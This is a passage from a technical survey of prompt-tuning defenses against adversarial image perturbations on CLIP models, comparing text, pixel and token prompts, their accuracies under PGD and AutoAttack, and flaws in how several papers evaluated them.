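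Li and colleagues give no figures for these failures, but Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, ran a similar comparison. They trained several methods on adversarial images at a budget of 8/255, starting either from standard CLIP or from an image classifier that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. The simplest method was a linear layer, which learns a vector and an offset for each class while the encoder stays frozen. A linear layer can reproduce the decisions of any fixed text prompt, so if even a well-trained one fails, a prompt has little chance. The other methods also train a linear layer, but they change the image embeddings too. These are the robust accuracies under PGD:

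| What is trained | Standard CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Standard CLIP, Caltech256 | Robust encoder, CIFAR-10 | Robust encoder, Caltech256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer only | 0.00% | 0.54% | 35.81% | 48.22% |
| Visual tokens at every layer | 24.87% | 4.86% | 54.25% | 46.79% |
| Small weight updates (LoRA) | 41.01% | 4.86% | 56.28% | 45.16% |
| All weights | 45.26% | 5.29% | 51.62% | 36.68% |

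On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, the linear layer on standard CLIP classifies 74.88% of the clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Methods that change the embeddings gain some robustness there, but changing the embeddings doesn't always work. On Caltech256, which has many more classes, even training all the weights barely helps standard CLIP.

Adversarial training is the more plausible reason for the difference, even though the robust encoder wasn't a version of CLIP and so differed from it in more than robustness. Hua and colleagues also tried an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same architecture as the robust encoder, and its linear layer scored only 0.21% and 0.50%.

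The 0.00% isn't an upper limit, though. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, because a tenth of the images are cats. Training did not reach even that accuracy, so the result supports the overlap explanation but doesn't measure how much the sets overlap.

AdvPT's gains on standard CLIP disappear when the attacker knows the prompt. In that setting, Zhang and colleagues found that AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced AdvPT's accuracy to 0.1% on both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, about the same as undefended CLIP.

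*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested AdvPT on what appears to be APT's robust backbone, judging by the nearly identical scores for hand-written prompts. At 4/255, with a shared context and all the training data, AdvPT raised robust accuracy from 10.4% to 15.3%, and APT raised it to 23.7%. AdvPT's prompt therefore helps on a robust encoder, but much less than a prompt trained on regenerated attacks. As on standard CLIP, some of the gain probably comes from ordinary tuning, since clean accuracy also rose, from 33.1% to 58.8%.

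A robust backbone helps because its embeddings move less. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) added random noise to clean images from 16 datasets and found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes. Random noise is far milder than an attack, so this is only indirect evidence about the reachable sets. In the two-image example, fine-tuning would be like reducing the reach from 30° to 10°, and the choice of boundary would then start to matter.

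### Several prompts for one image

Zhao and colleagues' own method, AMPT, gets around one of the restrictions on text prompts by learning several prompts and using a small network to compute each prompt's weight from the image embedding. The class vectors are the weighted averages, so they vary from image to image. This allows curved boundaries, which could in principle separate the cats at 20° and 80° from the dog between them.

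Curved boundaries don't solve the overlap problem, because two images with the same embedding still get the same weights, class vectors and answer. In the same test as above, AMPT reached 25.9% robust accuracy, 2.2 points more than APT, and 56.6% clean accuracy, 1.7 points more. The boundaries on this encoder could evidently be improved somewhat, but Zhao and colleagues' result gives no reason to think that text prompts make a robust backbone unnecessary.

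### Replacing the text encoder with a linear layer

If the encoder sets the limit, different ways of choosing the class vectors should reach similar robustness once they have enough freedom and data. Li and colleagues' comparison of APT with a linear layer is a good test of this. The linear layer replaces the text encoder entirely and trains on adversarial images, using the same frozen robust backbone as APT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets:

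| Encoder, budget and training data | Linear layer | APT, class-specific context | APT, shared context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255, all | 54.9% / 27.5% | 59.4% / 27.0% | 54.9% / 24.8% |
| ViT-B/32, 1/255, all | 71.1% / 56.9% | 73.5% / 57.1% | 70.9% / 54.3% |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255, 16 shots | 51.5% / 22.9% | 54.2% / 20.7% | 51.1% / 20.2% |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255, 1 shot | 19.2% / 8.5% | 28.1% / 8.1% | 33.1% / 11.4% |
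| ResNet50, 1/255, 16 shots | 50.1% / 39.1% | 60.2% / 39.3% | 58.4% / 38.3% |

With all the data, the linear layer and class-specific APT differ by at most half a point in robust accuracy at both budgets. They are also almost equal on ResNet50, a convolutional network. Both methods assign one vector to each class and compare it with the same frozen embeddings, so the reachable sets are the same for both. A class-specific context can also move each class vector separately, which gives it much of the linear layer's freedom. A shared context can't move them separately, and its robust accuracy is two to three points lower.

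Class-specific APT has higher clean accuracy than the linear layer. One reason may be that APT starts from the class names and what CLIP already knows about them, while the linear layer has to learn every class from the training images. That would also explain why the linear layer does so badly with one image per class. Li and colleagues found that the linear layer underfits ImageNet and that training it for longer did not help. With 16 shots on ImageNet, it had 31.9% clean and 12.9% robust accuracy, against 40.8% and 12.3% for APT with a shared context.

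Even with similar scores, both methods could fall short of the encoder's limit for the same reason, such as too little training data. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that the robustness lost by freezing the encoder depends on the dataset. With their robust encoder, the linear layer was the most robust of the methods in the table on Caltech256, but on CIFAR-10 it was about 20 points behind LoRA. Nern and colleagues also found CIFAR-10 difficult for an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet. Almost none of the CIFAR-10 images met their safety condition, and they think the likely cause is the large difference between ImageNet and these low-resolution images.

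Choosing the decision boundary well substantially improves robust accuracy, even when the encoder is frozen. When Hua and colleagues trained the linear layer on clean images, the robust encoder had 32.7% robust accuracy on Caltech256 and 19.9% on CIFAR-10. Training the layer on adversarial images raised both figures by about 16 points.

### Estimating the reachable set

An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so measured robustness is usually too high, and reachable sets may overlap even when the attack finds no common point. Li and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of class-specific APT, trained on all the data at 4/255, as 27.0% under 100 rounds of PGD and 22.5% under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack also lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 19.7% for the shared context and from 10.3% to 8.6% for hand-written prompts.

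Finding two perturbed images with the same embedding is harder still, because the search has to alter both at once. Bhagoji and colleagues found PGD ineffective at this and developed their own search algorithm. They tested it on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, and they used a different measure of perturbation size, so their numerical bounds do not apply to CLIP.

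## Visual prompts added to pixels or tokens

A visual prompt consists of learned pixels added to the image or learned tokens added inside the frozen encoder. Unlike a text prompt, it affects the image embedding, so it can change which embeddings an attacker can reach. In the earlier two-image example, no boundary protected both images when an attacker could move each embedding by up to 30°. A visual prompt that reduced this limit to 20°, or moved the two embeddings far enough apart, would make such a boundary possible.

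### What each kind of prompt can change

A pixel prompt is a pattern of color values that the defender adds to every image, often as a border. The encoder then receives $x+\delta+\phi$, where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation and $\phi$ is the prompt. Apart from clipping at pure black and white, the attacker can reach the same inputs as when attacking the picture $x+\phi$ with the same budget and no defense. Learning a pixel prompt therefore means looking for a pattern that shifts images to inputs around which the frozen encoder is more stable. If the encoder is fragile around nearly every picture, there may be few such inputs.

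Token prompts act on the computation itself. In a transformer, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights, called attention, add up to 1. Learned tokens take a share of this attention. Let $h$ be the average that an image token would have received without the prompt, $u$ the average over the prompt tokens alone, and $\beta$ the prompt's share of the attention. The new average is

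$$h' = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,u$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, a perturbation that shifts $h$ by 1 shifts $h'$ by 0.7, provided that $\beta$ and $u$ stay the same. They may change, because both depend partly on the image, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that draws attention away from the prompt. The formula is exact for a single attention head at the first layer with prompt tokens. After that layer, $h$ itself has changed, and the effects compound.

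The number of layers with prompt tokens seems to matter more than the number of tokens in each. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied both in FAP, their method for learning visual and text tokens together. On one dataset, going from two prompted layers to ten raised robust accuracy from 19.0% to 58.0%. Going from two tokens per layer to twelve raised it only from 56.9% to 61.8%. Text tokens were also added to more layers, so the visual tokens may account for only part of the gain.

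### One border for all images

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, were the first to try pixel prompts as a defense against adversarial images. Their adversarial visual prompting learns a single border from a clean loss and an adversarial loss together:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda L(x+\phi,\, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta+\phi,\, y)\Big]$$

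The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards them on attacked images. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the two terms have equal weight. Since $\phi$ appears inside the maximization, the training attack adapts as the prompt changes, as in APT.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with ordinary training, at a budget of 8/255. The results include two versions with a separate border for each class:

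| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (100 rounds of PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.92% | 0% |
| One border, clean loss only | 94.48% | 0% |
| One border, both losses | 27.75% | 16.7% |
| A border per class, learned separately | 19.69% | 13.58% |
| A border per class, learned together | 57.57% | 33.63% |

The single border adds 16.7 points of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 67 points. Li and colleagues reasonably call this trade-off unacceptable. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the border's limited capacity. One fixed pattern has to counter perturbations that the attacker designs separately for each image.

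### One border for each class

Giving each class its own border adds capacity but creates a new problem, because the defender doesn't know the class of a test image and so can't tell which border to use. Chen and colleagues try them all. They add each border $\phi^{(i)}$ in turn, record the score of the matching class $i$, and choose the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i f_i(x + \phi^{(i)})$$

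Using a separate border for each class fails if each border is trained only on images of its own class. A border trained only on cats can lower its loss by making the network classify any picture as a cat, and at test time it does the same to pictures of dogs. Chen and colleagues compare it to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer whatever else is in the picture. This explains why the separately trained borders do even worse than the single one.

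Their remedy is to learn the borders together, with three additional losses:

1. The true class, scored with its own border, should beat every other class scored with that class's border.
2. When the cat border is on a picture of a dog, "dog" should still beat "cat".
3. The score for "dog" on a dog picture should be higher with the dog border than with any other.

The second loss, which targets the backdoor effect, improves accuracy the most. On its own, it raises clean accuracy from 19.69% to 40.01% and robust accuracy under ten rounds of PGD from 13.91% to 25.40%. Adding the first loss raises these to 57.03% and 32.39%, while the third contributes little.

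The improvement is large, though the robust accuracy figures may be too high. Chen and colleagues describe the test images as adversarial against the original network, so it is unclear whether the attacker took the borders and the selection rule into account. The rule also requires one pass through the network per class, which would mean a thousand passes per image on ImageNet. With ten classes, they measured an inference time only 1.4 times that of the undefended network, presumably because a GPU can process ten copies of an image at once.

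### Pixel prompts on a robust CLIP

Li and colleagues included adversarial visual prompting in their comparison on 11 datasets. The class-wise version did poorly with CLIP, so they used one border for all classes, on the same TeCoA-trained backbone as APT and with hand-written text. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Training data | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
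| None (hand-written text, no border) | 45.2% / 32.1% | 33.0% / 10.3% |
| 1 shot | 44.6% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 10.5% |
| 4 shots | 45.0% / 32.4% | 32.4% / 10.8% |
| 16 shots | 45.7% / 33.6% | 32.7% / 11.3% |
| All | 50.6% / 39.0% | 34.4% / 13.1% |

The border no longer ruins clean accuracy, but it barely improves robustness. With 16 shots at 4/255, it adds one point of robust accuracy to the hand-written prompt, while APT adds about ten. Even with all the training data, it scores lower than APT's shared context does with four images per class. The gain is a little larger on a ResNet50, where training with 16 shots at 1/255 raises robust accuracy from 22.4% to 25.0%, compared with 38.3% for APT's shared context.

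This comparison probably understates how effective a border can be. As Li and colleagues write the training loss, the attack is computed without the border, whereas Chen and colleagues' version includes it. In APT's ablation, computing the attack without the learned prompt removed most of the benefit, so the same omission may have weakened the border here. On every dataset except ImageNet, the border also trained for at most half as many epochs as APT.

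Its size is uncertain too. Li and colleagues describe it as padding of size 52, chosen to match the 8,192 parameters of APT's shared context. A 52 by 52 pixel patch has 8,112 color values, roughly matching that count. A border 52 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image has 107,328 and would cover 71% of the picture.

Li and colleagues also combined the two defenses, tuning the text first and then learning a border for the tuned model. With all the training data and a perturbation size of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 54.9% to 54.2%. They conclude that the methods complement each other, but a gain of half a point is weak evidence for that. The border had added 2.8 points when used with the hand-written prompt, so most of its benefit disappears once the text is tuned.

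### Token prompts with the TeCoA loss

That robust backbone was trained with TeCoA, a loss that *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced and applied to both weights and visual prompts. For prompts, the loss has the same formula as APT's, but training adjusts the visual prompt while the hand-written class descriptions stay fixed. Because the text still comes from class names, the defender can tune the prompt on ImageNet and then use it with other classes. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* that prompting raised average robust accuracy from 6.57% for standard CLIP to 32.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.56% to 53.00%. Fine-tuning the weights with the same loss gave a robust accuracy about six points higher than prompting.

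According to Zhou and colleagues, these prompts contained about 240,000 learned numbers, made up of 200 tokens at the encoder's input and a border 40 pixels wide. Training them on the whole of ImageNet took 49.9 days on one GPU and gave 25.21% robust accuracy on other datasets at 1/255. Training with only 16 images per class took 0.65 days but gave 12.97%. That run also used a smaller prompt of about 70,000 numbers, so the lack of data may not explain the whole drop.

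Zhou and colleagues think visual prompts need so much data because the text is fixed. A hand-written description doesn't indicate how attacked images differ from clean ones, so the visual prompt has to bring the attacked images' embeddings back to fixed class vectors. They tuned prompts with 16 shots per class on a subset of each dataset's classes and tested on those same classes. Visual-only prompts reached 14.43% robust accuracy, and adding learned text tokens more than doubled it.

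### What training costs

Training a visual prompt takes more computation than training a text prompt because the gradient has to pass from the loss back through the image encoder's layers to the point where the prompt enters. Freezing the encoder's weights saves only the calculation of their gradients and doesn't shorten this path. Training also can't rely on stored embeddings like AdvPT's, because they become outdated whenever the prompt changes.

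With three PGD steps per batch, training a visual prompt under the TeCoA loss takes four forward and four backward passes through the image encoder, one backward pass more than APT. Adding a clean loss takes one more forward and one more backward pass. But the text encoder runs only once, before training, because the class vectors stay fixed. Visual prompting therefore requires modestly more computation than APT and much more than AdvPT.

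Long token prompts also add computation during both training and testing. A ViT-B/32 encoder turns a 224 by 224 image into 49 patch tokens and adds one class token. With 200 prompt tokens, every layer processes 250 tokens per image instead of 50.

### Smaller prompts and recent results

Visual tokens can work with far fewer parameters. In *TAPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose adapting the prompt to each test image, but one of their baselines is a fixed visual-only prompt for standard CLIP. According to the supplement (2025), this prompt has two tokens at each of nine layers, which comes to about 14,000 parameters. They trained it on 16 ImageNet images per class at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy over 11 datasets averaged 16.3% on ViT-B/16 and 10.5% on ViT-B/32, compared with 0.1% for undefended CLIP on both.

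AdvPT's text prompt has slightly more parameters, 16,384, but kept only 0.1% accuracy at the same budget when the attacker knew the prompt. One test may have been harder than the other, because Wang and colleagues give their attacker the model's architecture and parameters but don't say whether these include the learned tokens. But APT's text prompt also failed on standard CLIP, so the gap is more likely because visual tokens can change the embeddings.

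The baseline also casts doubt on the idea that visual prompts need to be trained on all of ImageNet. On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, it averaged 20.8% accuracy under PGD with ViT-B/32, compared with the 12.97% that Zhou and colleagues measured with the same encoder, budget and number of shots. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and Zhou and colleagues for 5, so the earlier prompt may have needed more training. Learned text tokens made little difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the two designs that included them scored 15.6% and 17.2% under AutoAttack on ViT-B/16.

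*TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) returns to pixel prompts, but learns a new border for each test image that its detector flags as adversarial. On standard CLIP with ViT-B/32 and an attack budget of 4/255, it averaged 39.7% robust accuracy under PGD over eight datasets, compared with 35.3% for R-TPT, which adapts a text prompt. Its clean accuracy stayed within half a point of undefended CLIP's. However, averaging CLIP's predictions over randomly augmented views, with no learned prompt, scored 34.3%. The border and the weighting of the views thus add about five points to a defense that depends mostly on random augmentation. An attacker who anticipates the augmentation may be able to get around the defense.

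Token prompts are still used in 2026, but more often as a variant than as the main proposal. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tests its training method on visual tokens as a low-parameter option and reports better clean and robust accuracy in several configurations. *TAME* favors learning separate prompts for the two encoders over a visual-only design, because separate prompts leave more freedom to correct the effects of an attack.

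## Tuning text and visual prompts together

Visual tokens can reduce how far an attack shifts the image embedding, and text tokens can place the class vectors where the remaining shift is less likely to change the predicted class. Few-shot adversarial prompt learning (FAP), which Zhou and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, learns both kinds of token at once on standard CLIP. Its successors either train such prompts differently or add new parts to the network, some of which are too large to clearly count as prompts.

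### How FAP links the two encoders

FAP inserts two learned tokens at each of the first nine layers of both encoders. It trains the visual tokens $P_v$ directly and computes the text tokens from them with a learned linear map, $P_t = h(P_v)$. MaPLe has the same structure but maps text tokens to visual tokens.

Zhou and colleagues reversed MaPLe's direction, deriving the text tokens from the visual ones, because training with MaPLe's version sometimes broke down, most visibly on pet breeds. The part of the loss that compares predictions on clean and attacked images fell to zero early on, while the clean loss stayed high. The text tokens had made the two predictions equal without making either correct. This can happen when all classes have nearly the same class vector, because every image, clean or attacked, then gets the same even probabilities. Text tokens derived from the visual ones have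 less freedom to produce this result. The reversal raised robust accuracy on the training classes from 35.3% to 39.2% with FAP's full loss, but made no difference with the plain TeCoA loss.

FAP has 0.42 million learned parameters. A map from a visual token's 768 numbers to a text token's 512 takes 393,216 parameters, so nearly all of FAP's parameters must be in the map. Once training ends, the defender can compute the text tokens and discard the map, which leaves a prompt of 23,040 numbers.

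### The loss

Let $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ be the predicted class probabilities for a clean image and its attacked version, and let $E$ be the image encoder with its visual tokens. FAP minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\,\big[1+\cos(E(x), E(x'))\big]\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big)$$

The cross-entropy term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The KL divergence penalizes disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions, so the training target for an attacked image is the clean prediction rather than the label. The factor in square brackets shrinks as the two image embeddings move apart, so the loss is lower when the embeddings differ but the predictions agree.

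Zhou and colleagues argue that without the factor rewarding separation, the prompt learns to weaken the training attacks, which lowers the loss but teaches it little. This is a real danger when the training attack has only two steps and may miss the worst perturbations. Rewarding separation still seems at odds with robustness, since a robust encoder's embeddings should barely move under attack, but the factor has less effect than it appears to. It multiplies the divergence, so it stops mattering once the predictions agree. While the embeddings are still close together, it is near 2 and mostly gives agreement more weight.

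An ablation separates the terms. These are accuracies on the classes used in training, averaged over 11 datasets, with 16 shots and a budget of 1/255:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA (attacked images and labels only) | 57.96% | 30.10% |
| Clean term and TeCoA | 48.18% | 26.57% |
| Clean term and KL agreement | 71.20% | 37.70% |
| The same, with cosine separation (FAP) | 70.60% | 39.15% |
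| The same, with squared-error separation | 77.73% | 20.34% |

Most of the gain comes from pairing the clean term with KL agreement, a combination that Zhou and colleagues took from TRADES, an older adversarial training method. Cosine separation adds 1.5 points, less than the 2.2-point standard deviation they report for FAP's robust accuracy across three runs. Encouraging separation more strongly hurts performance badly, as the last row shows.

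FAP improves on TeCoA partly by avoiding failed runs. When CLIP initially classifies the few training images poorly, the TeCoA loss can stall early in training. Tuning on clean images first fixed this in one such case, and the clean term in FAP's loss has the same effect without a separate stage. Across runs, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 11.7 points with independent tokens in both encoders and the TeCoA loss, compared with 0.8 points for FAP.

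### What FAP achieves

FAP's standard setting is a ViT-B/32 encoder, 16 shots, 10 epochs and two PGD steps per training image at 1/255. The test is 100 rounds of PGD at the same budget, and the attacker knows the prompts. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, list the averages over 11 datasets for FAP and its baselines:

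| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text tokens only | 60.7% | 6.4% |
| Visual tokens at the first layer, with a border | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| Independent tokens in both encoders | 58.6% | 30.8% |
| Visual tokens computed from text tokens | 64.2% | 33.0% |
| FAP | 65.3% | 34.6% |

The visual-only score is so low partly because training collapsed on some datasets. On food photographs, for example, clean accuracy was 1.07%, about what random guessing among 101 classes would give. FAP's lead in clean accuracy over the next-best design comes entirely from satellite images, where FAP scores 81.7% and the other design 55.0%. On the remaining ten datasets, FAP is about 1.5 points worse on clean images and 1.1 points better on attacked ones.

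Visual tokens do better on their own when they are added at every layer. In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 16 tokens at each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/16. Visual tokens alone reached 39.7% robust accuracy, text tokens alone 3.9%, and both together 43.8%. The visual tokens therefore supply most of the robustness, and text tokens add a few points. This fits the idea that moving the decision boundary helps only after the embeddings have become more stable.

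FAP is a few-shot method, but it needs eight images per class to catch up with untuned CLIP's clean accuracy. With one image per class, its clean accuracy averages 35.4%, compared with 61.9% for untuned CLIP. Few-shot tuning still saves a lot of data on ImageNet. With 16 images per class, FAP reached 25.06% robust accuracy on other datasets after 0.71 days of training on one GPU, nearly matching the older visual prompt, which took 49.9 days to train on all of ImageNet.

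The choice of attack matters more than any of these differences. Like the training attack, PGD in these evaluations usually has a step size of 1/255, equal to the whole budget. One step can move a pixel value from the middle of its allowed range to the edge, so the attack cannot make fine adjustments. When Zhang and colleagues retrained FAP for their NAP-Tuning paper and tested it with a budget of 1/255, its robust accuracy was 35.7% under PGD but 12.7% under AutoAttack on ViT-B/32, and 37.8% and 16.1% on ViT-B/16. Zhou and colleagues had seen a smaller drop with two of AutoAttack's four attacks, but it left FAP with almost no advantage over MaPLe-style prompts trained with the TeCoA loss. With prompts tuned on ImageNet and tested across 11 datasets, FAP scored 17.41% and the MaPLe-style prompts scored 17.40%.

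### Learning from a clean teacher

Adversarial prompt distillation, the method of Luo and colleagues, keeps tokens in both encoders but trains two copies of CLIP side by side. The copies start from the same standard weights, and each has its own prompts. The teacher sees only clean images. The student sees attacked ones and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

$$\text{student: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S(x'), T(x)) \qquad \text{teacher: } \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T(x), S(x'))$$

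FAP also compares its prediction for an attacked image with a clean prediction, but it uses a single set of prompts for both. Here the teacher can specialize in clean images, and the defender discards it after training. The second term in the teacher's loss, with $\beta = 0.2$, draws the teacher slightly toward predictions the student can match. Larger values of $\beta$ lower the student's clean accuracy, and above 0.4 the teacher becomes unreliable enough to hurt robustness as well. A teacher tuned in advance and then frozen still beats FAP on both clean accuracy and robustness, though by a smaller margin.

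Luo and colleagues trained every method for 50 epochs on ViT-B/16 but otherwise kept FAP's shots, budget and attack. Distillation averaged 75.7% clean and 48.4% robust accuracy, and FAP averaged 75.3% and 45.3%. They report that distillation also led by 3.4 points under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues retrained both methods on the same encoder and found the reverse under AutoAttack, with 13.6% for distillation and 16.1% for FAP. It is therefore unsettled which method is more robust.

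The results on the larger ViT-L/14 are harder to believe. Text tokens alone reach 38.0% accuracy there, although they cannot change the image embedding and achieve almost nothing on ViT-B/16. The attack may be failing. Distillation keeps 73.5% accuracy when the attacker has full access to the model, and 76.8% under a transfer attack, which does not use the defended model's own gradients. Full access therefore gained the attacker only about three points, compared with 15 on ViT-B/16. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the smaller encoder, so their results don't rule out a weak attack on the larger one.

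### Harder training images and matching explanations

ER-APT, the method of Jia and colleagues, keeps FAP's token layout and looks for better attacks to train on. PGD follows one path from one starting point and may end at a mediocre perturbation. ER-APT maintains nine perturbations of each image and improves them as follows:

1. Take one gradient step on each of the nine.
2. Keep the three that produce the highest loss.
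3. Make three more by adding random noise of up to a tenth of the budget to the survivors.
4. Make another three by taking weighted averages of random pairs of survivors.
5. Repeat from step 1, and after the last gradient step train the prompt only on the best three.

ER-APT uses two iterations, the same number as the PGD it replaces, so the noise and averaging affect the training images only once. A stricter baseline would run ordinary PGD from nine random starts and keep the best three results. That would show whether the evolutionary steps help or extra attempts are enough.

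ER-APT also adjusts the weights of the clean and agreement terms after each epoch, giving less weight to whichever loss is falling faster. The changes are small; if the clean loss falls to 80% of its previous value and the agreement loss to 95%, the clean weight drops from 1.0 to about 0.93 and the agreement weight rises from 1.5 to about 1.61.

In FAP's standard setting, ER-APT scores 66.6% on clean images and 36.2% under PGD, which is 1.3 and 1.6 points higher than FAP. It is more robust than FAP on ten of the 11 datasets, which makes the small gain more credible. Training takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. The paper's AutoAttack comparison is not useful because it reports higher accuracy for FAP under AutoAttack than under the weaker PGD attack, at 37.5% versus 34.6% overall and 41.9% versus 22.9% on ImageNet. A stronger attack at the same budget should not raise the same model's accuracy,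 so these figures cannot both be right.

CBA-FAPT (AAAI 2026) trains the prompts so that the attribution maps for clean and attacked images match. An attribution map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, so matching the maps helps against attacks that draw the model toward the background. It does not guarantee the right class, because both maps can highlight a dog's head while the model still predicts the wrong breed. Other recent methods in the family, CAPT, MoAPT and ADAPT, matter mainly for classes outside the training set.

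### Repairing features layer by layer

NAP-Tuning keeps the loss simple and changes the network. Zhang and colleagues add learned tokens at all 12 layers of both encoders, along with small networks called TokenRefiners. A TokenRefiner uses two layers to compute a correction from a token's vector, then adds the correction to that vector. Ideally, the correction is close to $-\Delta$ if an attack has changed a feature from $f$ to $f + \Delta$, and close to zero for a clean image.

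Visual tokens dilute a perturbation by taking up attention. A TokenRefiner instead takes each damaged token as input and can correct each one differently. The refiners in the image encoder provide most of the benefit, but those in the text encoder also help. The attacker doesn't change the text, so the text refiners presumably help by adjusting the class vectors to fit the refined image embeddings.

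Training adds the loss on clean images to a weighted loss on attacked ones. The weight rises along an S-shaped curve,

$$\alpha(\tau) = \frac{5}{1+\exp\!\big(-10(\tau/T_{\max} - 0.5)\big)}$$

so it starts near 0.03, passes 2.5 halfway through and ends just below 5. The network learns the classes first and the attacks later. Training runs for 90 epochs with five PGD steps per image at 1/255. On the pets dataset this took 99 minutes, compared with 91 for FAP, 95 for distillation and 123 for TeCoA.

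With 16 shots on ViT-B/16, NAP-Tuning averages 73.5% clean accuracy, 49.9% under PGD and 48.9% under AutoAttack. Its lead over FAP under PGD is less impressive than the paper suggests, because the paper reports 37.8% for FAP, while Luo and colleagues got 45.3% when they trained it. They also got 48.4% with distillation, only 1.5 points below NAP-Tuning. NAP-Tuning stands out because its accuracy is only one point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the retrained FAP and distillation each drop more than 20 points.

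Some of NAP-Tuning's gain may come from its stronger training attack. It trains against five PGD steps, while FAP and distillation train against two. Zhang and colleagues report that training against five steps without refiners collapses to near-random accuracy, so the refiners may help largely by making it possible to train against the stronger attack.

Two further measurements support the claim that tuning text and visual prompts together stabilizes the features. Under attack, the image embedding moved by an average of 8.67 in undefended CLIP and 8.63 with AdvPT's text prompt. Visual tokens alone reduced the shift to 4.87, FAP to 3.58 and NAP-Tuning to 1.96. FAP's shift is surprisingly small, given that its loss rewards separation between clean and adversarial image embeddings. In the second measurement, NAP-Tuning's robust accuracy on the flowers dataset fell from 86.5% at an attack budget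 of 1/255 to 17.1% at 4/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. This decline suggests that NAP-Tuning does more than obscure the gradients the attack uses, since a defense that only did that would often keep some accuracy even at budgets that should defeat it.

Average clean accuracy is eight points above untuned CLIP's because of big gains on aircraft, cars and flowers, but some datasets show large losses. Accuracy falls from 85.8% to 60.6% on food photographs and from 66.7% to 57.6% on ImageNet. The defense also depends on having enough training images. With one per class, it averages 40.6% clean and 14.1% robust accuracy.

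### Passing information both ways

FAP's prompts are the same for every image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, compute new ones for each image by letting the two encoders inform each other:

1. Encode "a photo of a [CLASS]" for every class. These fixed class vectors are the anchor.
2. A small network turns the class vectors into visual tokens, and the image encoder processes the image with them.
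3. A second small network turns the image embedding into a shift of the learned text tokens, and the text encoder computes new class vectors.
4. The first network turns these into new visual tokens, the image encoder runs again, and the result goes to the classifier.

The method does this for 32 randomly augmented views of the image and combines the predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings resemble one another. The training setup, number of shots and attack follow FAP's standard setting. The reported average accuracy is 72.7% clean and 65.1% robust, and the robust figure is nearly double FAP's.

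Much of that robustness comes from the random views. On textures at 4/255, the same trained model scores 10.3% with one view, 19.4% with two and 47.2% with four, and adding more views doesn't help. In another ablation, Liu and colleagues removed the anchor and both small networks, and robust accuracy at 1/255 on a dataset of common objects was still 84.5%, compared with 67.3% for FAP.

Random views also make the model harder to attack with ordinary PGD, because each gradient reflects only one random draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradients over several draws. FAP has no randomness to average over, so its ordinary PGD score is the fair comparison. All these results are for 16 shots and 1/255:

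| Dataset | Closed loop, ordinary PGD | Closed loop, EOT with four draws | FAP, ordinary PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common objects (Caltech101) | 92.0% | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Textures (DTD) | 57.6% | 19.3% | 31.3% |

On both datasets, the closed loop is less robust than FAP once the attacker accounts for the randomness. Simply restarting PGD eight times also reduces accuracy, from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures and from 85.2% to 54.9% on pets. The headline average of 65.1% therefore does not measure accuracy against an informed attacker.

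Liu and colleagues support the loop with a stability theorem. Suppose one pass around the loop shrinks differences between image embeddings by a factor $q < 1$. Then repeated passes converge to a fixed point $z^\star$, and a perturbation $\delta$ moves that point by a limited amount:

$$\|z^\star(x+\delta) - z^\star(x)\| \le \frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|$$

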